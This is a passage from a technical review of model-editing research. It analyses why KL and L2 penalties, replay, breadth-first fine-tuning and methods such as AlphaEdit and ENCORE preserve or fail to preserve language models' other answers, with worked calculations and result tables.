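At least six mechanisms could make a penalty less effective on single edits. De Cao and colleagues directly tested one, the gap between distance in the weights and change in behaviour, but in a learned editor rather than in ordinary fine-tuning. Other experiments give partial evidence on three more: which inputs a KL penalty covers, whether averages hide damage, and whether small losses build up. The last two, missing information about how far an edit should reach and the choice of reference model, are inferred from how the methods work.

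It is partly an inference that penalties protect less on single edits than across tasks, because none of the main editing papers also tested the same penalty on a sequence of tasks. Penalties usually protected other answers in isolated edits but weakened the edit. When edits were made in a stream, the KL penalty failed mainly to preserve past edits. An explanation therefore has to account for weakened edits and the loss of past ones, as well as damage to unrelated answers.

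### Distance in the weights and change in behaviour

De Cao and colleagues argue that a limit on weight changes doesn't account for how the weights determine the outputs. Language models are highly nonlinear, so a tiny change in the weights can completely change the outputs for many inputs. Unequal curvature has a similar effect even for small changes, because the model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

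In this test, the learned editor with an L2 constraint changed far more of the model's other answers than the one with a KL constraint. The L2 version also cut accuracy on FEVER from 77.1% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. With the KL version trained on rephrasings, most of the remaining errors were on claims the model had been uncertain about before the edit.

The fine-tuning results in the same paper suggest otherwise. An L∞ limit also restricts distance in the weights, yet it prevented most of the damage to other zsRE answers. Curvature is unequal in task sequences too, so unequal curvature helps explain why L2 might do worse than KL, but is less useful for explaining why both would do worse on single edits. The explanation would be much weaker if a plain L2 penalty matched a KL penalty in ordinary fine-tuning at the same rate of edit success.

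The optimiser may make the problem worse. When De Cao and colleagues edited zsRE answers, the gradients were largest in the first layer that reads the question and the last layer that writes the answer. But fine-tuning changed all the layers almost equally. The cause was RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. On the first step, that average contains only the current gradient $g_i$, so the change in weight $i$ is

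$$\Delta\theta_i\;\propto\;-\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^2}}=-\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i).$$

RMSProp therefore moves two weights with gradients of 1 and 0.01 equally far. If gradient descent moved the first weight by the same amount, it would move the second only a hundredth as far. Forgetting grows with the square of the distance, so RMSProp could cause 10,000 times as much forgetting as gradient descent by moving the second weight.

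Most of these edits needed only one step, and L2 and KL penalties don't change the first step away from the reference model. Both are at their minimum at the reference weights, so their gradient there is zero. A norm constraint can still shrink the step afterwards. Training on a new task takes thousands of steps, and the penalties can affect all but the first.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the KL penalty clearly changed the results of Mitchell and colleagues, whose edits could take up to 100 steps. An even spread of changes isn't always harmful either, since RMSProp did less damage than gradient descent in Sinitsin and colleagues' image classifier.

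The type of answer also matters, because generated text changes more easily than a yes-or-no label. The probability of a FEVER verdict can fall from 90% to 51%, a KL divergence of 0.35 nats, without changing the verdict. A generated answer has many alternatives that are nearly as likely, and it can change at any of several tokens. If each of five tokens independently has a 95% chance of staying the same, the whole answer has a 77% chance. This could help explain why the KL penalty protected accuracy better on FEVER than on zsRE in the streams of edits.

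### One example doesn't show how far a change should reach

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that norm constraints may work well when there are plenty of fine-tuning data, but not when there is only one example. A simple calculation shows why this could be true of a plain L2 penalty. Let $f(x)$ be how far the new answer leads the old one on question $x$, and let $g_x$ be the gradient of that lead with respect to the weights. For small changes, training on the edited question $e$ with an L2 penalty gives

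$$\delta=s\,g_e,\qquad \frac{\text{change in }f(x)}{\text{change in }f(e)}=\frac{g_x\cdot g_e}{g_e\cdot g_e}.$$

The penalty's strength affects only the size $s$, which cancels out of the ratio, so a stronger penalty shrinks the edit's effect on every question by the same factor.

Suppose the edited question is "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and the ratio is 0.8 for "Who is the UK PM?". It might be 0.9 for "Who is the prime minister of India?", which shares more words with the edited question. If both answers change after a shift of the same size, no penalty strength can update the answer to the rephrasing without also changing the answer about India. A training set with thousands of questions would include questions about other countries, whose gradients would help to separate the rephrasing from the question about India.

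Strictly, a penalty only shrinks an edit when the penalty is plain L2 and the change is small. EWC also changes the edit's direction because it restrains some weights more than others, and a KL penalty can change the direction to preserve the model's outputs on the inputs it samples. But neither penalty specifies which questions the edit should affect.

An edit can change unrelated answers or fail to carry over to a rephrased question. Mitchell and colleagues show both errors with their learned editor, MEND, on a T5 model with 770 million weights. After an edit naming Opel as the maker of the Astra, the model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though it still gave the correct maker for the Mustang. After an edit about who designed the Burj Khalifa, the model gave the new answer to "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" but not to "What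 firm did the Burj Khalifa?" Weakening the edits might fix the errors about cars, but it would not help the model answer the rephrased question.

No experiment in these papers isolates this mechanism, but some results are relevant. Training De Cao's KL-constrained editor on rephrasings as well improved its generality on FEVER without making other answers worse, which is consistent with the idea that the editor had lacked information about the scope of an edit.

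A penalty that improved both generality and locality would count against the explanation. Jeong and colleagues report one such case with KLOD, which adds KL penalties to fine-tuning and stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough. Compared with fine-tuning without these changes, KLOD raised accuracy on rephrasings from 55% to 68% and the share of unchanged predictions on locality prompts from 8% to 29%, over 3,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama 3, however, accuracy on rephrasings fell from 56% to 47%. The researchers also trained on all 3,000 edits together, which provides much more information about scope than one example does.

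### Inputs that the penalty doesn't cover

Random sampling is unlikely to find the questions most at risk. The FT+KL baseline of Mitchell and colleagues sampled at most 100 inputs per edit. De Cao's version of the zsRE training set has 244,173 examples. If ten of them were closely related to the edit, the chance that 100 random draws would include any of the ten is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{244{,}173}\right)^{100}\approx0.4\%.$$

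The penalty could still protect related questions through the weights they share with the sampled questions. But this protection can fail, because MEND's training also measured the KL term on random inputs and MEND still made mistakes about cars. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that these inputs were not challenging enough and suggest choosing harder ones.

Even on a sampled question, the penalty may cover only part of the model's behaviour. Comparing two models on every possible answer would take too much computation, so Mitchell's team compared their probabilities only at each token of the answer recorded in the dataset. This comparison covers every possible first token, but after that it assumes the model has written the recorded answer so far. The original BART model got only 22.1% of questions right, so the penalty often left out the later words of the answer the model would have given.

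Poor coverage could also explain why the model loses past edits early in a stream, but it is a less convincing explanation later. Huang and colleagues don't report how many past edits their pool of examples held. If it held all of them, an average batch would have included about 36 past edits by the end of the long zsRE run, yet the model lost most of its past edits.

An experiment by Jeong and colleagues suggests that the choice of inputs for measuring the KL penalty matters a lot. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 and measured the penalty only on the edited prompts. Without the penalty, only 2% of the model's predictions on locality prompts stayed the same. Adding it at the positions where the model writes its answer raised this to 41%. The penalty left out the new answer and compared the relative probabilities of the others, so it didn't directly oppose the edit.

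This result supports measuring the penalty on inputs close to the edit, but also shows that a penalty can protect inputs it never samples. Jeong's team didn't compare this penalty with one measured on random inputs. A direct test would run FT+KL twice with the same number of penalty inputs, once using random questions and once using questions closely related to the edited one. If both versions protected related answers equally well, poor coverage would be unlikely to explain the weaker protection on single edits.

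### Averages that hide concentrated damage

Suppose that an edit shifts 10 of 1,000 inputs by 2 nats each and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean divergence is only

$$\frac{10\times2+990\times0}{1000}=0.02\text{ nats}.$$

The average shift would be the same if each of the 1,000 inputs had shifted by 0.02 nats. But a shift of 0.02 nats can't change the model's top answer if that answer leads by more than 20 percentage points, whereas a shift of 2 nats can reduce an answer's probability from 99% to about 13%.

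Even a strong penalty can allow damage concentrated on a few inputs. Raising Johnson's probability from 5% to nearly 100% lowers the edit loss by about 3 nats. FT+KL usually multiplies the edit loss by 0.01, so this lowers the combined loss by 0.03. Badly damaging ten inputs in a thousand raises it by only 0.02. If the model has no less harmful way to learn the answer, training can still lower the combined loss while doing this damage.

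Averages can also hide damage when a model is trained on a sequence of tasks. The problem is likely to be worse in editing, because one example mainly affects inputs that resemble it, and because an edit is usually expected to leave every other answer unchanged.

In the closest test, Huang and colleagues compared patches trained with a KL penalty to patches trained with their memory loss, which targets the worst cases. The memory loss worked much better on zsRE. It also used more examples, but that may not explain the whole difference, because reducing its pool from 40,000 examples to 5,000 lowered its scores only slightly. A cleaner test would compare two KL penalties on the same batch, one applied to the average and one to the worst cases.

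If damage is concentrated in a few inputs, the mean divergence should be well above the median. Jeong and colleagues measured both after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. The prompt figures in the table combine edited prompts, rephrasings and locality prompts. The answer figures cover only edited prompts and rephrasings, and exclude the new answer. All figures are in nats.

| Positions | Training | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
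|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Fine-tuning without KL penalties | 2.32 | 2.48 | 5.59 |
| | KLOD | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Answer | Fine-tuning without KL penalties | 8.37 | 8.57 | 16.72 |
| | KLOD | 0.17 | 0.36 | 3.12 |

Without the penalties, the outputs changed a lot almost everywhere, and the 99th-percentile change was only about twice the median. With KLOD, the changes were much smaller but less even, with the 99th percentile about 8 times the median for prompts and 19 times for answers. Concentrated damage therefore doesn't explain why unpenalised fine-tuning did so much harm over thousands of edits, but it could explain part of the harm that remains under a penalty.

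### Small losses over many edits

If each edit flips 0.5% of the answers that earlier edits left unchanged, the share still unchanged is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, after 100 edits and less than 1% after 1,000. Ten tasks with the same loss per task would leave 95%. To keep 90% of the answers through 1,000 edits, each edit could flip only about one in 9,500 of the remaining answers.

Published results allow a check on whether losses really compound at a constant rate. For other answers and test accuracy, the calculation raises the share that survives each edit to the power of the number of edits. Past edits need a different formula, because the newest ones have had less time to be lost. If each past edit has a probability $r$ of surviving each later one, the expected share left after $T$ edits is

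$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{T-1}\right)=\frac{1-r^T}{T(1-r)}.$$

The table gives predictions for longer runs, based on the rate of loss estimated from short ones. The first row uses the results in *WISE*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, for fine-tuning one layer of Llama 2. The other rows use the FT+KL results of Huang and colleagues.

| What should survive | Short run | Predicted for long run | Actual long run |
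|---|---|---|---|
| Other answers, Llama 2 | 96% after 1 edit | 2% after 100 | 23% |
| Test accuracy, zsRE | 92.5% after 139 | 21% after 2,821 | 97.4% |
| Past edits, zsRE | 39% after 139 | 2% after 2,821 | 14% |
| Past edits, FEVER | 49% after 63 | 3% after 1,250 | 16% |

Losses were smaller than predicted in every case. Some answers are probably easier to lose than others, so early edits remove those and later edits have less effect. Later edits can also restore lost answers, which may have happened with test accuracy on zsRE.

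Damage also levelled off when Jeong and colleagues used KLOD to make CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B. Predictions stayed the same on 45% of locality prompts with 500 edits, 34% with 1,000 and 29% with 3,000. More than three quarters of the loss at 3,000 edits was already present at 500. The researchers trained all the edits in each set together, so this measures the effect of more facts rather than of more updates in a row.

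Accumulation clearly contributes to the damage in some long series of edits, but the constant-rate calculation overestimates its effect. Accumulation also can't explain anything that goes wrong in an isolated edit.

### The choice of reference model

In a stream of edits, a penalty that measures change from the latest model instead of the original one never registers the total drift.

How much this matters depends on whether the edits push the model in the same direction. Suppose that each edit causes a divergence of 0.0001 nats from the model before it. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance. After 100 equal changes in the same direction, the total distance is 100 times larger and the divergence from the original model is about

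$$100^2\times0.0001=1\text{ nat}.$$

The divergences the penalty measured across the 100 changes add up to only 0.01 nats. If the changes were in unrelated directions, the expected total divergence would also be about 0.01 nats, and renewing the reference would leave very little divergence unmeasured.

The papers used these reference models for their KL terms:

| Paper | How it made edits | Reference model |
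|---|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues | One edit to a fresh copy | Original model |
| Mitchell and colleagues | One edit to a fresh copy | Original model |
| Huang and colleagues | A stream of single edits | "Pre-edit model", probably the latest one |
| Jeong and colleagues | All edits trained together | Original model |

When each edit starts from a fresh copy of the original model, the original and latest models are the same, so a renewed reference can't explain the main results of De Cao's or Mitchell's team. It could matter only for the streams of edits.

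Huang and colleagues write in their appendix that the KL loss requires running examples through the "pre-edit model and post-edit model separately". In a stream of edits, "pre-edit model" most naturally means the latest model before each edit, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly for FT+KL.

Some of the results would be easier to explain if the reference was the original model. In that case, the penalty would pull the model back towards its original mistakes on any past edits in the pool. On FEVER, the penalty reduced edit retention, while accuracy on other claims stayed almost exactly at its original level. If the reference was the latest model, the penalty would have helped preserve any past corrections in the pool. Retention could still have fallen if the penalty left each new answer only slightly more likely than the old one.

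None of these papers compares the two reference models, so the effect of renewing the reference is untested. A direct test would repeat the same sequence of edits with each reference and measure both past edits and other answers. If the total drift was the same in both runs, renewal could not be the cause. KLOD kept the original reference and still changed more predictions as the number of edits grew, so keeping it isn't enough to prevent damage.

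## Is the training procedure to blame rather than the penalty?

The training procedure is partly to blame. Models lose many past edits because researchers usually train on one edit until it works and never return to it. Training on all the edits together lets a model keep nearly all of them, even without a penalty. But joint training can still change most of the model's other answers, and a KL penalty prevents some of those changes.

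*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning seemed to be a weak editing method because researchers had usually adapted it to imitate edits that arrive one by one.

### Two ways to train on the same three edits

Suppose that a model needs three corrections: A about the British prime minister, B about Messi's club and C about the maker of the Astra. Depth-first training, the usual procedure in editing research, finishes one edit before starting the next:

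1. Train on A, step after step, until the model gives the new answer.
2. Do the same with B.
3. Do the same with C, then stop.

Breadth-first training, the standard way to fine-tune a model, makes repeated passes over all three:

1. Shuffle the edits and divide them into small batches, such as C with A, then B alone.
2. Take one training step on each batch, using the average of its gradients.
3. Reshuffle and repeat for a fixed number of passes.

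A small calculation shows why the order matters. Let each edit's score be the new answer's lead over the old one. All three scores start at −1, and depth-first training raises each in turn to 1. Suppose the edits interfere, so that each unit gained on one lowers the other two by a quarter of a unit.

| Depth-first training | Lead on A | Lead on B | Lead on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −1 | −1 |
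| After training on A | 1 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| After training on B | 0.38 | 1 | −2.13 |
| After training on C | −0.41 | 0.22 | 1 |

Every edit worked when it was made, but the model has gone back to its old answer on A. A second pass in the same order would bring the leads to 0.56, 0.84 and 1, so the model would keep all three edits.

Keeping all three edits requires a larger change to the model. If the leads depend linearly and equally strongly on the weights, raising all three to 1 moves the weights about 1.5 times as far as the single pass did. Neither procedure protects the answers to other questions.

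### The controlled comparison

Yang, Tang and colleagues compared the two procedures on three models with seven or eight billion weights, using 1,000 edits from zsRE or CounterFact. Both versions trained on one edit per step, so only the order differed. The table gives the zsRE results, in percent, for FT-M, which fine-tunes part of the model on each complete new answer. General ability is the average score on five standard tests, including school mathematics, translation and general knowledge.

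| Model | Measure | Before editing | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Edits retained | – | 75.3 | 99.7 |
| | Success on rephrasings | – | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| | General ability | 57.3 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral | Edits retained | – | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| | Success on rephrasings | – | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| | General ability | 44.8 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Edits retained | – | 58.7 | 99.8 |
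| | Success on rephrasings | – | 34.6 | 77.6 |
| | General ability | 58.5 | 25.4 | 34.3 |

On CounterFact, edit retention likewise rose from between 60% and 80% to 99.9%.

The depth-first losses fell mainly on the oldest edits. By the end of the zsRE run, Llama 3 retained 51% of the first 200 edits and 96% of the last 200. After five breadth-first passes, it retained at least 97% of every group of 200. This is strong evidence that later edits had overwritten earlier ones.

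General ability stayed far below its original level, and in Mistral the breadth-first procedure made it slightly worse. Larger batches improved FT-M considerably but slightly reduced its generality. Yang, Tang and colleagues explain that the gradient from a single example is erratic and that averaging over several examples makes training steadier.

The comparison varied the procedure but not the strength of any penalty. It included FT-L, an older baseline with an L∞ limit on weight changes, but FT-L retained at most 0.6% of the edits under either procedure. Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that FT-L trains on only the last token of each answer, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the limit.

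### Which weights to train

They then looked for the best part of each model to train. In Llama 3, they tried five parts of each of the 32 layers, with a separate run of 1,000 zsRE edits for each of the 160 choices. Almost any choice gave near-perfect edit retention. Generality was highest when they trained early layers, but general ability survived best when they trained a single feed-forward matrix in a later layer. They prioritized general ability and chose one such matrix in layer 22.

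The method, LocFT-BF, combines this choice with breadth-first training in batches. After 3,000 edits from any of three datasets, all three models retained about 99% or more of the edits, and their general ability scores fell by at most 3.4 points. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights retained 99.8% of 100,000 zsRE edits, though it gave the new answer to only 57.6% of rephrasings. Its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

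Training order only partly explains why general ability is preserved. Freezing everything outside one matrix is also a strict constraint, since most weights stay at their reference values. When Yang, Tang and colleagues trained all of Llama 3's weights on 3,000 zsRE edits, the model retained 98.5% of the edits, but its general ability score fell from 57.3 to 40.4. Training one matrix with the same software kept the score at 56.0. Qwen2.5 lost no general ability either way, so the need for this protection varies between models. The researchers also used three of the five ability tests to help choose the weights, which may make the method look somewhat better than it would on new tests.

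### Other answers can still change

Yang, Tang and colleagues measured general ability instead of locality because they consider it a more direct and rigorous test of side effects. But tests of general ability can miss some side effects, because a model can still translate German and solve school math problems after many of its answers about particular people and places have changed.

Jeong and colleagues measured both after making 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with LocFT-BF. They also added an ordinary KL penalty at the positions where the model writes the edited answers. All figures are in percent.

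| Breadth-first training | Edits retained | Success on rephrasings | Other predictions unchanged | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| With KL penalty | 99.8 | 54.2 | 22.6 | 51.5 |

The penalty preserved many more of the other predictions without reducing edit retention, and generality hardly changed. This is the clearest evidence that the procedure and the penalty address different problems. More than three quarters of the other predictions still changed, however, so the protection was poor. The damage was smaller on zsRE, where 51% of other predictions stayed the same without a penalty and 86% did with the modified KL penalties in KLOD.

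The two teams disagree about how much general ability Llama 3 loses after it is edited on CounterFact. Yang, Tang and colleagues found almost no loss, while Jeong and colleagues, using Yang and Tang's code and the same matrix, saw the score fall from 62.1 to 41.9. Both teams found almost no loss on zsRE. It is unclear why the CounterFact results differ, but the difference weakens the claim that LocFT-BF preserves general ability.

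A separate comparison in *CrispEdit* (2026) also found that training on edits together helps retention more reliably than it helps locality. With 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, sequential fine-tuning retained 78.6% of the edits, while ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on them together, retained 99.7%. The locality score fell from 89.4 to 51.6 with sequential fine-tuning and to 47.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On zsRE, ordinary fine-tuning did better on both measures.

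### An earlier version of the argument

Gangadhar and Stratos had already defended ordinary fine-tuning in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They trained GPT-J on 10,000 edits together and changed the usual procedure by computing the loss only on the answer. For each edit, they also added 15 versions with random text in front and 20 random facts that the model should not change, which brought the training set to 360,000 examples.

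| Training on CounterFact | Edits retained | Success on rephrasings | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Adding reworded edits | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| Adding random other facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |

Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. Training on all the edits together did not protect facts about related subjects, and neither did the first two changes. Adding other facts raised the score for related subjects from 38.0 to 72.0, close to its original level. The added facts served the same purpose as the inputs of a KL penalty, but through replay.

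The replay protected only the kind of text it contained. The edited model's writing became very repetitive, and its fluency score fell from 622 to 352. When Gangadhar and Stratos added ordinary Wikipedia text to the training, fluency recovered to 609 and the combined editing score fell only from 86.5 to 84.8.

### Repeated passes are a form of replay

Breadth-first training trains on every past edit again on every pass, so it is replay with all the edits stored. Sequential editing is hard because the model must learn the newest edit without training on the earlier ones again, and breadth-first training removes that restriction. Its success shows that the restriction causes much of the loss of past edits, but not that a KL or L2 penalty can prevent the loss when the restriction applies.

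Hartvigsen and colleagues' periodic retraining fits this interpretation. It helped T5 keep its past edits but hurt its performance on the original task, because it replayed only edits.

Yang, Tang and colleagues reply that edits rarely arrive one at a time in practice. They propose adding an urgent correction to all past edits and starting a new fine-tuning run. For requests that can wait, they suggest collecting small batches first. They consider both options practical because training is fast.

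The first option becomes expensive as edits accumulate. At their reported 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit in Llama 3, one run over 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes. Starting a new run on the whole set after each edit would take

$$0.27\times(1+2+\dots+3000)\approx1.2\text{ million seconds},$$

or about 14 days of computing in total. Collecting edits in groups of 100 would reduce this to about three and a half hours. Either way, the owner has to keep every past edit. Training only on the newest group would bring back the original problem, with groups overwriting one another instead of single edits.

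Storing a summary of past edits may sometimes be enough. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) shows that MEMIT can make edits one after another and reach the same result as a single batch, provided that each update accounts for the earlier edits, which the usual sequential version ignores. MEMIT treats each edit as a linear regression problem in one layer, so the loss on past edits is exactly quadratic and a stored matrix can replace the examples, as the full curvature matrix did in the two-task theorem. When fine-tuning a deep network, a stored matrix cannot replace the examples exactly.

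*The Labyrinth and the Thread* (2026) similarly recommends making sequential updates match a one-time edit. In its tests, perplexity rose above 300,000 when they didn't match. This supports Yang, Tang and colleagues' emphasis on procedure, but it also makes their distinction between procedure and penalty less clear, because a quadratic penalty that preserves all the relevant information about past edits can have the same effect as training on them again.

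### Tests that gave away part of the answer

The older results also depend on how researchers tested the edited models. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that common tests greatly exaggerated how often edits worked. One problem is teacher forcing, which gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer while it predicts the next one.

Suppose the desired answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edited model would begin with "Marie". The test marks the first word wrong, then gives the model "Wilhelm" and has it predict the next word. If the model correctly predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen", it scores two out of three, although a user would have seen the wrong name.

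The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so a model that wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" would get full marks if the correct answer was "April 1st".

Yang, Sun and colleagues made isolated edits with six editing methods on three models, then compared the usual tests with more realistic ones. The realistic tests put a short instruction before the question, let the model write its own answer until it reached a stopping mark, and had another language model judge it. On the realistic tests, average edit success fell from 96% to 44% for zsRE and from 97% to 56% for CounterFact. For QAEdit, a new collection of 19,249 questions from standard question-answering datasets, it fell from 96% to 39%.

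They added the changes one at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are edit success in percent.

| Test | FT-M, question only | FT-M, with instruction | ROME, question only | ROME, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 100.0 | 93.7 | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| Model uses its own earlier words | 100.0 | 80.0 | 96.7 | 85.1 |
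| Judge marks the whole answer | 100.0 | 75.1 | 95.4 | 78.3 |
| No cut at the correct length | 20.2 | 52.8 | 47.8 | 55.6 |

Teacher forcing mattered mainly when the test added an instruction. Cutting off the output hid more failures than teacher forcing did, especially for FT-M. Many of the models gave the desired answer but then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false.

Some of these failures may come from how researchers prepared the edits rather than from forgetting. Editing datasets usually leave out the marker that makes a model stop writing. Yang, Tang and colleagues added it to the desired answers for every editing method. They also tested the models on text the models generated themselves, so teacher forcing can't explain the 99% retention they reported.

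The marker doesn't explain all the differences between the two papers. After 1,000 depth-first zsRE edits with FT-M, Mistral retained 46.5% in *The Mirage of Model Editing* and 41.1% in the later experiments with the marker. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.3% and 75.3%, but the later experiments used a version trained to follow instructions.

### What this means for the older results

The FEVER results are largely unaffected because a verdict of true or false has no earlier words to supply or ending to cut off, so Huang and colleagues' finding that FT+KL kept fewer past FEVER edits than FT still holds. However, their experiments were depth-first, so they don't show how the same penalty would perform if training also returned to past edits.

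The zsRE results need more caution. Jeong and colleagues found that 77% of the desired answers in their zsRE sample had more than one token, compared with 1.3% in CounterFact. High zsRE scores from teacher-forced tests may therefore hide many wrong answers. *The Mirage of Model Editing* lists *WISE* among the papers that used such tests, so EWC's 76% edit retention after 1,000 edits to Llama 2 is probably too high. Many CounterFact tests only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers, so a model can pass without ever writing the new one.

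Teacher-forced tests can inflate locality scores as well as edit success scores. After isolated zsRE edits to Llama 3 with FT-M, locality was 95% under the usual test and 60% under the realistic one. After 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence, it was 13% and 0.4%, respectively. Nobody has rerun the old comparisons of FT and FT+KL under realistic conditions, so it is unknown whether the penalty's advantage in locality would grow or shrink.

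Some newer comparisons with fine-tuning don't test penalties. When Jeong and colleagues ran FT-L and FT-M as depth-first baselines, they set the KL penalty and weight decay to zero and used no norm constraint. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 retained about 1% of the edits with either method. This is evidence against depth-first fine-tuning without penalties or a norm constraint, but it doesn't show how much a penalty would have helped.

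## Which newer forms of these penalties preserve other answers better?

Three recent editing methods limit change more selectively than a plain L2 penalty or a KL penalty on random inputs, and each preserves something that ordinary fine-tuning tends to lose. ENCORE retained far more past edits than MEMIT, the method it extends. CrispEdit kept a model's general abilities almost intact but did little to protect facts about related subjects. KLOD preserved many more of a model's other predictions, though fewer than half of them on CounterFact. All three were tested on groups of edits rather than on single edits made one after another, and none was compared with FT+KL or EWC.

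### Editing a layer as a store of facts

MEMIT and ROME are locate-then-edit methods, which change only the layers that seem to hold a fact. For each subject, they treat the vector that enters a feed-forward matrix as a key and the matrix's output as the value. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, give the example of changing the capital of Malaysia to Singapore, which takes two steps:

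1. Use gradient descent to find a value for "Malaysia" that makes the model answer "Singapore". No weights change yet.
2. Use a formula to change the matrix so that it returns this value for Malaysia's key and nearly the old values for other keys.

In MEMIT, the second step minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lambda_p\lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the matrix $W$. The columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and new values of the edits, and the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to preserve. The last term penalises changes to the outputs, as a KL penalty does, but it covers the outputs of one layer instead of the whole model.

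The penalty's curvature is proportional to $K_0K_0^\top$, so it resembles EWC with the full curvature matrix instead of the diagonal. Editors usually estimate $K_0K_0^\top$ from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *AlphaEdit*). They can then store the estimate and reuse it for any number of edits.

Fang's team argue that MEMIT gives too much weight to the new facts and too little to the old ones. AlphaEdit replaces the penalty on old keys with a constraint:

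1. Find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ and keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01. The old keys have almost no component in these directions.
2. Build a projection matrix $P$ that removes all other directions from a change.
3. Choose the change $\Delta P$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2 ,$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of past edits. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, $\Delta PK_0$ would be zero too, and the layer would return exactly the old value for every sampled key. The directions with this property form the null space.

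If keys have two entries and every old key is a multiple of (1, 0), AlphaEdit can change only the weight on the second entry. To raise the output by 1 for an edit with the key (0.6, 0.8), that weight must rise by 1.25. For an edit with the key (1, 0.01), it must rise by 100, and the penalty on $\Delta P$ strongly discourages such a large change. Edits that closely resemble old facts are therefore hard to make.

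Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. With AlphaEdit, 98.9% of the edits worked, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. The score on related subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's guarantee didn't prevent this loss because it covers only the sampled keys. Even for those keys, the guarantee is approximate because the remaining eigenvalues aren't exactly zero.

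AlphaEdit's advantage may come only partly from the projection. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* shows that AlphaEdit's sequential updates are formally equivalent to a one-time edit, which suggests that the way it accounts for past edits also helps keep it stable.

### Overfitting and growing weights

Gupta and colleagues extended the test to 10,000 edits, made in 100 groups of 100, and found that AlphaEdit also damaged the models. They attribute the damage from locate-then-edit methods to overfitting and to growth in the edited matrices.

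The overfitting happens during the search for a new value. Before editing, Llama 3 gave the correct answers to CounterFact questions an average probability of 49%. After single edits, it gave the new answers an average probability of 77% with MEMIT, 75% with AlphaEdit, and 99% with EMMET, a version of ROME that can make several edits at once.

Their remedy is to stop the search once the new answer is the most probable one after each of several random opening texts, or a few steps later. This lowered the average probability to 41% with MEMIT and 33% with AlphaEdit. Over 10,000 edits, early stopping raised the share that Llama 3 retained with AlphaEdit from 72.7% to 88.4%, apparently because later edits did less damage, which outweighed any tendency of the weaker edits to be overwritten more easily.

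The second problem is the growing norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, it had grown more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit. This matters because a language model adds up the outputs of its layers:

$$h^L=h^0+\sum_{i=1}^{L}a^i+\sum_{i=1}^{L}m^i .$$

Here $h^0$ is the input, $a^i$ is layer $i$'s attention output, which combines information from different words, and $m^i$ is its feed-forward output. If a few terms become very large, they dominate the sum. In the original Llama 3, the feed-forward output of layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total size of these terms. After the edits, it accounted for 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together accounted for 85%. These large terms help the model produce the new answers, but they also outweigh information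 from other layers that it needs for other tasks.

ENCORE combines early stopping with a penalty of $\lambda_n\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ in MEMIT's objective. Gupta's team call this a norm constraint, but it is a plain L2 penalty, not a hard limit. The solution is

$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)K_1^\top\left(\lambda_pK_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top+\lambda_n I\right)^{-1}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ adds the same penalty in every direction. Without it, the editor can move the weights a long way in directions that the sampled old keys hardly use, with almost no penalty. Those directions may still matter for text outside the sample.

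This penalty probably measures change from the latest matrix before each group of edits, because if $W$ were always the original matrix, the formula would discard all earlier edits with each new group. The penalty therefore limits each update but not the total drift, though it still greatly slowed the growth of the matrices.

The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama 3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Each test checks which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

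| Method | Edited facts | Rephrasings | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
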